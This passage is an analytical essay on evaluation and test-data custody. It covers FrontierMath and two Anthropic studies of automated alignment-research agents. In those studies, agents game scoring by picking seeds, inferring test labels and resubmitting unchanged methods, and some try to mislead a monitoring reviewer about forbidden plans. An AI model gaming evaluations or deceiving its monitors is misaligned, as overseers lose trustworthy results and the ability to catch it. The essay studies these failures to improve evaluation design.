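Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but Epoch had not done so consistently.

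The held-out set was not ready when OpenAI announced its score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote in January that the set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% figure, though Glazer personally believed it.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that 50 problems with visible statements were not a real holdout, because if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve them, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to do the same. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would not allow an independent evaluation. That was too pessimistic, as Epoch has since published scores for several OpenAI models on held-out problems.

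Some commenters on LessWrong objected that a promise not to train on the problems was too narrow. A company could still use the problems to score many small experimental models and keep the training methods that did best. FrontierMath would then be search data, even if no model trained on it. OpenAI denied using the benchmark to guide the development of o3, but outsiders could not check this.

### How Epoch holds the benchmark now

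Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. It also held back more of the next set of problems. FrontierMath now has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a harder set, Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, as of early 2026 OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. It also had 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with solutions, while Epoch withheld the statements and solutions of the other 20. This largely answers Romer's objection for those 20 problems.

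Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark now has 338 problems, 12 of them public, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset.

Because the test is divided, Epoch AI can check whether OpenAI's models do better on the problems whose solutions the company has. The table combines the GPT-5.4 Pro results with those for its predecessor in Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

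| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch withholds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch found no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro results, and neither of the GPT-5.4 Pro differences was statistically significant. But the held-out sets are too small to rule out a substantial advantage. For Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +25 points.

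The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier than the ones OpenAI has, which could hide an advantage on the latter. If the two parts were equally difficult, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. MIDRC uses stratified sampling to avoid this sort of mismatch. Epoch could look for it by testing models from other companies, which have seen neither part. If those models show the same gap, the held-out problems are easier.

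### Comparing the possible holders

The holder of the test data should have little reason to leak it, and should be able to run the method and refuse when a developer wants another try.

| Holder | Incentive to leak or misuse the data | Ability to run the method | Ability to refuse a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong, since a higher score helps its product | Full | Weak, since it would be refusing itself |
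| Funder | Strong if it also develops AI, otherwise weak | Depends on what the developer hands over | Good if the contract gives it control |
| Regulator | Weak | Limited if it relies on companies' own tests | Strong, since it can withhold approval |
| Consortium | Mixed, since its members may also develop methods | Good if developers submit working programs | Good if its rules set a limit |
| Independent evaluator | Weak, unless it depends on a developer's money | Good for open models, poor for closed ones | Good, unless a contract limits it |

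Whether the test holder can run the method itself affects secrecy as well as convenience. MIDRC's contestants sent their programs to the organisers, so the test images never left the organisers' hands. Epoch can't run a closed model itself, so it has to send its problems to the developer's servers. After technical problems with OpenAI's API, it entered the Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website by hand. OpenAI's computers have therefore received the 20 withheld problem statements, which now stay secret only if the company doesn't store or read them.

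A training recipe found by an AI agent would be even harder for an outside holder of the test data to run. The holder would need a developer willing to share the recipe and enough computing power to train a model with it, perhaps several times.

A consortium has a different weakness because its members supply the test data. The hospitals that contribute to MIDRC presumably keep their original images, so researchers at one of them could train on images of sequestered patients without access to MIDRC's copy. The contest's conflict-of-interest rule excludes people with prior access to the test data, but it relies on their honesty.

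Independent academics who run a test can refuse to evaluate a company's models. In June 2026, mathematicians ran a test of ten new research questions, and 30 anonymous referees marked the answers over two days at Harvard. Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that the organisers turned down offers to test companies' internal models and accepted only publicly available systems. As a result, no company could use the test to choose between unreleased models.

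MIDRC's planned role in FDA submissions combines two of these holders, since the consortium would run the test and the FDA could reject the product. This looks better than either one alone, but it still needs a limit on repeated use. A proposed audit authority would provide a similar outside check on agent-found methods, while some research teams have had to seal their own test sets.

### Errors that outsiders can't find

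The main objection to closed test data is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. In May 2026, for example, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June revision corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark. By then Epoch had been publicising the benchmark for 19 months.

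Outsiders had been able to check only a few public sample problems from FrontierMath. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a reader reported that the first one made no sense as stated. The problem's author agreed that one formula was wrong but thought calling the whole problem nonsense went too far. Epoch corrected the error.

Such errors can change the outcome of a final test. If a third of the answers in the key are wrong, correct answers to those items earn no points, and a true improvement of 6 points will appear as 4. A good method could then miss a registered threshold of 5 points.

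Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a broader complaint about medical AI in *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*. Apple reported that it could estimate a person's age to within about three years from the pulse sensor in its watch, but it has not released the data. The best model that Karpurapu and colleagues trained on public pulse recordings was off by 5.2 years on average, compared with 7.0 years for guessing the average age every time.

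This does not refute Apple's result, because the public recordings were single pulses measured at the finger, while Apple had long recordings from the wrist. Only a test on comparable data could settle the matter, which is largely their point. But they propose independent testing platforms as well as public datasets, and the example they follow is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested companies' face recognition systems since 1996. So they object mostly to developers holding their own data.

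A holder can also publish a small random sample and keep the rest private. If 42% of the problems are faulty, a random sample of ten has about a 0.4% chance of containing no faulty ones. But the sample helps only if competent people check it, and the reader who found the faulty formula believed nobody had reported it before.

The holder can look for errors itself, as Epoch eventually did, but should do so before the final run. While evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch found faults in two problems and gave that model and several others extra credit. Those corrections may well have been right, but a holder who checks only answers marked wrong will find the errors that lowered a model's score and miss those that raised it. The registered plan should therefore include rules for handling faulty items, and the people who judge those items should not know which method gave which answer.

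Single use makes it easier for outsiders to check the test data, because the holder has little reason to keep the data secret after the evaluation and can publish it unless privacy or a contract prevents this. MIDRC, for example, withholds its competition cases only until the competition ends. Outsiders can then look for errors that affected the verdict, although they will find them only after the verdict has been reached.

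Some tasks don't need hidden answers because there is no answer key to leak, and anyone can inspect the questions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a newer collection of unsolved mathematics problems whose solutions a program can verify. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a similar set of 68 problems that uses the proof checker Lean. This approach works only when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, so it is little help in evaluating chest X-ray readings or new training methods.

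## Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, where agents could query the test set without limit

In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues hid every correct label from their agents but let them request scores as often as they liked. The agents' best score was far above that of the human researchers, but the agents also gamed the test in ways none of the authors had predicted.

### The problem and its score

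The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of a problem that people will face if they have to train AI systems whose work they can't reliably judge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem with two language models, using a small one in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the more capable system.

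The experimenters train the small model, or teacher, on correct labels and then have it label new examples. They train the larger model, or student, on those labels, some of which are wrong. They also train a copy of the larger model on correct labels, and its accuracy is the ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that students usually do better than their teachers, which they would not if they merely imitated them. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2.

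Their measure is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as a fraction:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it has reached the ceiling. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. Dividing by the gap between teacher and ceiling magnifies small differences in accuracy. In this example, one more percentage point of accuracy raises the PGR by 0.05, and with a ceiling of 70% it would raise it by 0.1.

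### The agents' result

Wen and colleagues used two small open Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23.

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own sandbox and a vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours, which cost about $18,000.

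Some of the methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them at a lower learning rate. The five methods that Wen and colleagues describe in detail scored between 0.62 and 0.93, so several different approaches beat the human result by a wide margin.

But the comparison with the two authors is uneven, because they tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and made far more attempts. A training run took less than two hours, so 800 hours was enough for hundreds of runs.

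### What the evaluation server returned

The researchers removed the correct training and test labels from the sandboxes. Agents sent their test predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. They could do this without limit, so, as Wen and colleagues write, "essentially our test set is a validation set". The agents also used the scores to decide what to try next, which made the test set search data as well.

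The test set included out-of-distribution items, which came from different sources than the training examples. Researchers normally use such items to check whether a method works beyond the data it was developed on, but here the agents could adapt to them too. The study's evidence that the methods generalise well to the held-out chat data is therefore weak. A second team of nine agents, which started without assigned directions, searched for methods on the same dataset.

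Feedback was hard to restrict in this study because the agents had only the weak teacher's labels, so the server was their only source of correct answers. In most machine learning projects, an agent can set aside some labelled training data and check its ideas there. The lack of such data is a good reason to give agents plenty of scores during the search, but the final result could still have been measured on items that were not used for those scores.

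Other research groups have made that separation. The system in *AIRA_2* (2026) divides its labelled data into parts for search, selection and testing. It scores candidates on all three but never passes the test scores to the agents or to the program that coordinates them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) keeps the test data out of the agent's working environment, and only the operator runs the final evaluation, after the search ends. Wen and colleagues drew their out-of-distribution chat items from two public benchmarks, and could have kept one benchmark off the server until the agents had finished.

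### How the agents gamed the test

Two kinds of gaming depended on the returned scores. The first was seed picking. A training run's result depends partly on its random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the best-scoring model and used it to train the next generation, so luck could build up from one round to the next.

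Agents also used the scores to infer the correct labels of the test items they were least sure about. Wen and colleagues describe agents doing this for five items. The direct effect would be small, since five more correct answers would raise the PGR by 0.025 on a test of 1,000 items with a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling. But an agent with unlimited submissions could infer the labels of many more items.

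Other tricks, including the dataset shortcuts described earlier, did not need the scores. On the coding task, which was to judge whether a program was correct, agents wrote tests and ran the program. This gives accurate labels without using the teacher or the student, so it provides no evidence about how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model.

A sealed final test would remove the benefit of picking seeds and inferring labels, but it might not remove the benefit of exploiting dataset shortcuts. Wen and colleagues warn that in mathematics and coding, high-scoring methods that exploited patterns in the data passed even the out-of-distribution test.

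The design of that test suggests why. For coding, it used harder problems from the same collection as the training problems. Harder problems would probably lower every model's success rate, but some models would still be right more often than others, so grouping the solutions by the model that wrote them would still work. To catch a shortcut, a test has to break the pattern the shortcut uses, and researchers can design such a test only if they know the pattern exists.

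The researchers tried to patch the environment, but the agents found new ways around the patches. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the gamed entries. This makes the 0.97 more credible, but its credibility still depends on the researchers having recognised every trick. They had predicted none of the tricks, so they must also have decided what to exclude after seeing what the agents did.

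Clear instructions may reduce the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes 13 research tasks for other models, one of them based on this environment. In preliminary experiments, agents rarely gamed a task when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, although some seed picking remained.

### Why a cap on submissions did little

Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the gaming only when the limit was very tight, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. The paper does not give results for individual limits.

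The finding is plausible because the inflation of a winning score by luck shrinks slowly as the number of candidates falls. If the candidates were equally good and their errors independent, cutting the submissions from 1,000 to 100 would remove less than a quarter of the inflation, and cutting them to ten would still leave almost half.

A limit of ten queries also makes the search much harder. Over 300 hours, an agent would get one score every 30 hours, enough time for at least 15 training runs. Without correct labels of its own, it would have little idea which runs had helped. Instead of limiting the number of queries, Bertran and colleagues limited each reply to whether a new model had beaten the previous best.

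A separate final test set would have let the researchers keep the unlimited feedback, at the price of a second set of labelled data.

### Moving the methods to mathematics and coding

As a further check, Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat task to the mathematics and coding datasets. They allowed themselves to tune the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), but not to add or remove any component of a method.

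According to Anthropic's summary, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The best human-tuned method scored about half as much on coding. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code.

The transfer results are the best evidence that the agents found a real improvement. Luck in picking the top score probably can't explain the chat result. On a test of 1,000 items, with a student accuracy of 75% and a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, the standard error of the PGR is about 0.07, treating the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling as known exactly. If the errors of 200 equally good methods were independent, the best score would be about 0.19 too high, but the agents beat the human researchers by 0.74. Adapting to the scores could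 have inflated the result further, but a method that had only adapted to particular chat items would have had no advantage on mathematics.

It is unclear how close to 0.97 the method would score on new chat data. The drop to 0.47 on coding might mean the chat score was inflated, or only that the method suits coding less well. The researchers could have distinguished between these explanations by testing the methods on new chat items, but they tested them on different tasks instead.

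Wen and colleagues also checked for overfitting by tracking the methods' complexity, which rose at first and then levelled off while the scores kept improving. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent can overfit by picking a random seed that happens to score well, which doesn't make the method more complex.

Agents had also worked on the mathematics and coding datasets before, and the shortcuts they found there led the researchers to choose chat for the main search. That earlier work may not have influenced the two chat methods, but the researchers knew both datasets well when they chose which methods to transfer. They also do not say which scores guided the tuning. If those scores came from the same items as the final figures, 0.94 and 0.47 are each the best of several attempts.

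### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one method at production scale. They used Anthropic's training infrastructure to train Claude Sonnet 4 on a dataset of preferences about helpful replies. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Picking the best of several configurations tends to exaggerate a gain, so the experiment fairly clearly failed to find one.

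Published accounts disagree about which method failed in the trial. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method had shown no significant improvement. Wen and colleagues give a more detailed account, in which the trial did not test the winning method. They identify the failed method as one that had scored 0.78 on the chat task, well below the winning method's 0.97.

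They suspect that the trial failed because of how they measured the model's own preferences. They had asked it for a forced choice between two replies, and the signal was too weak to correct the teacher's labels. This explanation may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, so it needs a new trial. The model, the data and the training system had also all changed at once, and any of them could have caused the failure.

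### What a registered final test would have fixed

The researchers met only part of the protocol for a one-time evaluation. They froze the components of the two methods before the transfer test but left most other decisions open, and they describe no preregistration. They also held the test data themselves, so no outsider could have stopped them from running the test again. To their credit, they reported the failure on coding and the null result on Claude Sonnet 4.

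| Decision | In the study | In a registered final test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Two methods that the authors picked | The top scorer, after exclusions under written rules |
| Components | Fixed | Fixed |
| Settings | Tuned for each new dataset | Fixed, or tuned by a set procedure on separate data |
| Random seeds | No stated plan | A set number of runs, with the average as the result |
| Threshold for success | None given | A minimum gain over the best human-tuned method |
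| Test data | Datasets that agents had already worked on | Items that no agent or author had used |

The choice of candidates shows why a written selection rule would help. Anthropic's summary calls the two transferred methods the highest-performing, while Wen and colleagues call them "representative". The weaker of the two relies on the student's untrained predictions, which is a closer match to the method that scored 0.78 than to the one that scored 0.93, so the pair may not have been the top two. Picking representative methods is reasonable, but it leaves more room for judgement than picking the top scorers.

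The missing threshold matters most for the coding result. The best method's score of 0.47 on coding would have narrowly failed if the authors had required it to recover half of the gap on each dataset, but narrowly passed if they had required it to double the human-tuned score. With the 1,000-item test assumed above, the 95% interval around 0.47 would run from about 0.33 to 0.61, too wide to show whether the method met either threshold. A team that sets the threshold before testing can calculate how many items it needs.

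In the original weak-to-strong study, Burns and colleagues checked their methods against the correct labels many times during development, but throughout the project they held out about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike worked on both that study and the one with agents. The researchers could have taken a similar precaution in the agent study by reserving a new chat dataset and a student from another model family until the search was over.

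A single-use final evaluation would have taken little compute. One of the agents' more compute-intensive methods trained 16 models for a single result. At under two hours per run, that is about 32 hours at most, compared with 800 hours of search. Wen and colleagues recommend that future projects test agent-found methods on entirely new datasets, and Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark from their agents in the follow-up study.

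## Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, with frozen method papers and a hidden benchmark

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a follow-up to the weak-to-strong study by two of the same researchers and a new colleague. Under its stricter rules, agents recorded each method before anyone knew its score, and one benchmark stayed hidden from them throughout the search.

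### The search

The agents looked for training methods that would make a small open model less prone to one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each of ten faults, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel until their scores stopped improving, for at most 48 hours. They shared a literature survey, a forum and a leaderboard. Each method could train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.

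Every fault had three to five search benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (trained − untrained) / (1 − untrained)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero overall, even if it improves the others.

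In one experiment, agents used a single benchmark to develop methods against prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing. Their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but 2% on a second, and it widened the gap by 12% on a third.

The table gives the main results. The researchers later tried the method on a larger model, and the last column shows that model's size relative to the original.

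| Fault | Methods proposed | Gap closed on search benchmarks | Hidden benchmark | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | 2× |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | DeceptionBench | 4.5× |
| Prompt injection | 151 | 79% | InjecAgent | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | StrongREJECT | 1.8× |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | Scenes using WinoBias occupations | 2× |
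| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | PrivaCI-Bench, GDPR part | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | MACHIAVELLI, unseen games | 4.7× |
| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | SummEdits | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | SciQ | 2× |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | SYCON-Bench | 2× |

For power seeking and privacy, the hidden items came from a benchmark that the agents were also optimising, so these two are easier tests of whether a method generalises.

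### The commitments before each score

Before training, an agent wrote a "mini-paper" on its method. The paper explained why the method should work, cited at least five earlier works, and specified the loss function, the data and the training settings, but contained no results. The system froze the text under a permanent identifier before returning any score, then posted the same text with the score. An agent therefore couldn't invent a new rationale after a method happened to do well.

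Two AI monitors then checked the proposal. One read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, or training data from the agent or any larger model. The other compared the code with the mini-paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something needed to reproduce the run. Approval covered only that exact code, so an agent that edited it had to apply again.

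A separate evaluator scored the trained model. The agent submitted weights rather than predictions and received only the overall score, the fraction closed on each benchmark, and a pass or fail on general abilities. This made it much harder to infer individual answers than in the weak-to-strong study, where agents could query the test set without limit. Chen and colleagues' single-benchmark experiment suggests that agents can overfit a benchmark without seeing its test examples, although the paper claims that an agent "cannot overfit a benchmark" under that condition.

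The hidden benchmark's files belonged to a separate user account, and only the evaluator could read them. The operating system blocked the agents' account from opening the files, so keeping them secret did not depend on the agents following instructions.

The hidden benchmarks use mostly public datasets, and the agents could search the web, so the main secret was which dataset the researchers had chosen. The agents' briefing did not name the hidden benchmark. The main text says the briefing never mentioned it, while an appendix says the briefing told the agents that one existed.

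An agent could still have trained on data from a hidden benchmark by accident. For example, the best human idea for reducing deception used facts from SciQ, a public set of science questions that was also the hidden benchmark for concealing uncertainty. This did no harm because the two faults had different tests. The code monitor, which also checked for hidden benchmark data, was the safeguard against an agent training on the benchmark for the fault it was trying to fix.

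### Why a frozen method is not a registered test

A mini-paper resembles a preregistration because its author can't change it after seeing the result. But it only describes a method. It doesn't specify what score would count as success or which of the proposed methods the researchers will report. The agents proposed 221 methods for sycophancy, and the highest score was still the best of many, however carefully they had documented each method.

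The mini-papers show how large the search was, because failed proposals leave a record too. But the charts of the ten main runs show 1,660 proposals, while the analysis of the mini-papers covers 1,601. Of the 59 proposals missing from the analysis, 37 are for power seeking.

Chen and colleagues describe their selection rule in the paper, but they do not say they registered it in advance. Registering the final analysis would have required one more document, written before anyone opened the hidden benchmark.

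### How the hidden benchmark became a validation set

At first the hidden benchmark served as a final test set. Chen and colleagues took the top method on the leaderboard for each alignment failure and scored it on the hidden benchmark. In all ten cases, the method beat the untrained model. The hidden scores were not used to choose these methods, so selection did not inflate the results. If the methods had no effect, each would have about an even chance of beating the untrained model, and all ten would do so about once in 1,000 attempts. This is good evidence that the methods have some effect, although even a tiny gain counted as beating the untrained model.

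The researchers also used the hidden benchmark to choose one method per fault to test on larger models and on Petri, the behavioural audit. They chose from the leading methods, which an appendix gives as the top three. Using the benchmark for selection made it a validation set and left Petri as the test.

The choice probably added little bias. If three methods each had a true accuracy of 70% on a benchmark of 200 items, about the average size in this study, each score would have a standard error of 3.2 points. If their errors were independent, the best of the three scores would be about 2.7 points too high on average. Picking the best of 150 such methods would have raised this to between 8 and 9 points.

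Still, once the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to compare methods, it could no longer serve as a fresh final test. They used it again when they retrained the chosen method on larger models. The method kept its advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the original. A lucky training run can't explain that, because each larger model needed a new run, but the method may have been chosen partly because it suited the particular items in the benchmark.

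The paper lists the hidden benchmark for every fault, and future agents can find that list by searching the web, so other teams can't reuse these benchmarks as hidden tests either. Anyone who runs the released code again should choose new ones.

A single hidden benchmark can also miss a serious weakness. The prompt-injection method failed on two unfamiliar benchmarks, but it closed 69% of the gap on InjecAgent, the hidden benchmark for that fault, according to a chart in the first version by Chen and colleagues. If InjecAgent had been the only check, the method would have appeared to generalise well.

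### Results on Petri

In a Petri audit, one language model invents a scenario meant to provoke the fault and talks to the model under test. A second rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used for both roles. The researchers ran conversations of one, three and five turns, and the model trained with the chosen method was safer than the untrained model for almost every combination of fault and length. Results were similar for the larger models.

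Ten faults at three lengths give 30 comparisons on the original models alone. A registered plan would have named one length as primary, so readers would know how much the exceptions matter.

For two faults, Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods from the leaderboard, with 100 conversations per method:

| Method, by rank on the search benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
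| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the winner closed 86% of the distance to the safest possible audit rating, compared with 79% on the search benchmarks. On deception, it closed only 28% on the audit, compared with 82% on the search benchmarks. The two scales measure different things, so the figures need not match, but the deception result is much weaker on the audit.

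The winners were also hardly better than the median methods. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search benchmarks may stop being informative beyond a certain point, that small models may have little room left to improve, or that returns may diminish. Four methods on each of two faults are too few to tell which explanation is right, but the result suggests that the last hours of searching did little to improve the behaviour the audit measures.

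### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers recruited 28 people through a contractor, all with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and could spend up to eight hours on each. The researchers implemented every idea and ran the training with three random seeds. On all seven faults, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

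The people never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat this as a direct comparison. Both sides were also scored on the search benchmarks, where the agents had received feedback throughout. A fairer comparison would let each side submit one method and score both on the hidden benchmark or on Petri.

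The size of the agents' lead also depends on which methods are averaged. For deception, Anthropic reports in its summary that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%. The first figure averages the winners of several long searches, while the second averages six untested proposals. Anthropic also reports a much smaller lead in the same summary, with the agents' best method doing 20% better than the best human one.

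An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for a human researcher to spend eight hours on one idea. But the $4 covers only API inference, not the GPUs that trained and tested every method.

### Cheating that the monitor caught

After each run, another monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and the researchers excluded those 39. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category.

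Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well. None of the 39 became a reported method.

Freezing the method can't prevent this kind of repetition, because the mini-paper and the code remain accurate. The evaluator already identifies the exact code it has approved, so it could return the old score whenever the code is unchanged, but an agent could get around that with a trivial edit. Retraining the leading methods with new seeds and averaging the results would be a stronger remedy.

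The 2.4% is a minimum, since it counts only the cheating that the monitor recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

### When Petri became the search score

The researchers also tried the approach on a model close to the frontier. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap across all ten faults, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

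In this trial, the agent was trying to raise its Petri score. The 65% is therefore the best of more than 50 scores from the search, and the trial had no held-out test. The true gap from the released model is probably greater than seven points. The researchers could have held back some audit scenarios, or a different audit, until the search ended.

They also used Petri as the search score in two week-long runs on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. A model can most easily look safe on such an audit by refusing more requests, so they decided in advance to reject any method that made the model refuse harmless requests measurably more often. In the 32-billion-parameter run, the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but broke this rule, and the best method that passed every check scored 21.6.

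Both winners only just passed the refusal check, the 72-billion winner by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. A long search tends to find methods that pass a noisy check by chance, for the same reason that it finds lucky high scores. A final test should therefore repeat both the main measurement and the checks for side effects on new data.

### How the claims changed between versions

Chen and colleagues made stronger claims in the first version of the paper than in the later one:

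| Subject | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* | *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* |
| General abilities | "preserving" | "largely preserving" |
| Human submissions | "methods" | "one-shot methods" |
| What decides if a fix works | "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" | "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" |

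Chen and colleagues kept the first title on Anthropic's research blog but already wrote "largely preserving" in the summary. The company's own announcement still says the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

The evidence doesn't support that last claim. The winning methods lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The researchers changed the claim between versions of the paper, but both versions report these same figures in an appendix.

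The methods passed because the rule was lenient. A method failed only if its 95% interval lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 prompts, that requires a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points, whereas an ordinary test of the difference would detect a drop of about 10. A smaller sample would have made the rule even easier to pass.

Medical trials that aim to show a new drug is no worse than an old one use the opposite rule, which requires the data to rule out a loss larger than a margin set in advance. With a margin of 5 points, a method that lowered IFEval by 10 points would have failed. The researchers would need more than 200 prompts to apply this rule fairly, because otherwise many harmless methods would fail too.

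The versions also differ on the search benchmark for jailbreaks. The first lists persona-based attacks and PAIR, an automated method, while the later one lists PAIR and GCG, another automated method. The change may be a corrected error. A list registered before the runs would show which attacks the agents had faced.

### What an outside holder would add

Chen and colleagues chose the hidden benchmarks, held the data and ran the final audits themselves. The operating system blocked the agents from the hidden data, but the researchers had no similar restriction. Readers have to trust their statement that they did not use Petri results to select anything. An outside party holding the hidden data could confirm this by receiving one frozen method per fault and logging every evaluation.

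The holder could also write new audit scenarios and use another company's model, or people, to rate the conversations. In the study, Claude models proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, conducted the audits and rated the answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that shared weights, data and training may make AI outputs more correlated than human ones, and that optimisation concentrates the remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. If the Claude models share a blind spot, a method could exploit it at every stage.

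Petri itself is open source, so it would not be an obstacle. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute used a pre-release version to build evaluations.

Retraining the methods behind the ten main results would take unusually little compute for training recipes. Each winning method is a self-contained program that trains an open model in about half an hour, so retraining all ten with three new seeds each would take roughly 15 GPU-hours, plus the audits. For the Opus 4.8 trial, however, only Anthropic has the early version of the model, so an outside holder would have to send its test conversations to Anthropic's servers, as Epoch does with its problems for closed models.

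## A Philadelphia Fed forecasting study with a holdout opened after the search

Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had AI agents search for a better way to combine economic forecasts, and assembled the final test data only after the search had ended. In three separate runs, the agents found methods that looked better than a simple average of the forecasts. On the later data, one of these methods lost its advantage, and none was significantly better than the average.

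### Four files and a holdout

Shin adapted Karpathy's autoresearch loop to economics. The protocol uses four files: the script, evaluator and log described earlier, and a written contract with the goal, rules and budget. The final test set, or holdout, stays outside the agent's workspace, and the researcher uses it for scoring after the search.

The agents could have edited the evaluator. Shin relied on the logs and version history to detect any such change afterwards, whereas Chen and colleagues used the operating system to block access to their hidden benchmark. Shin's public archive has the logs and the final code but not the full version history, so an outsider can read what the agents tried but can't rerun most of the rejected scripts.

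### Combining forecasts of euro-area growth

Every quarter, the European Central Bank asks professional forecasters how fast the euro-area economy will grow. Shin used the forecasts of 23 of them. A simple average is a surprisingly hard method to beat for combining these forecasts into a single figure. Giving more weight to the better forecasters should help in theory, but the weights have to be estimated from few past quarters, and errors in them can reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it.

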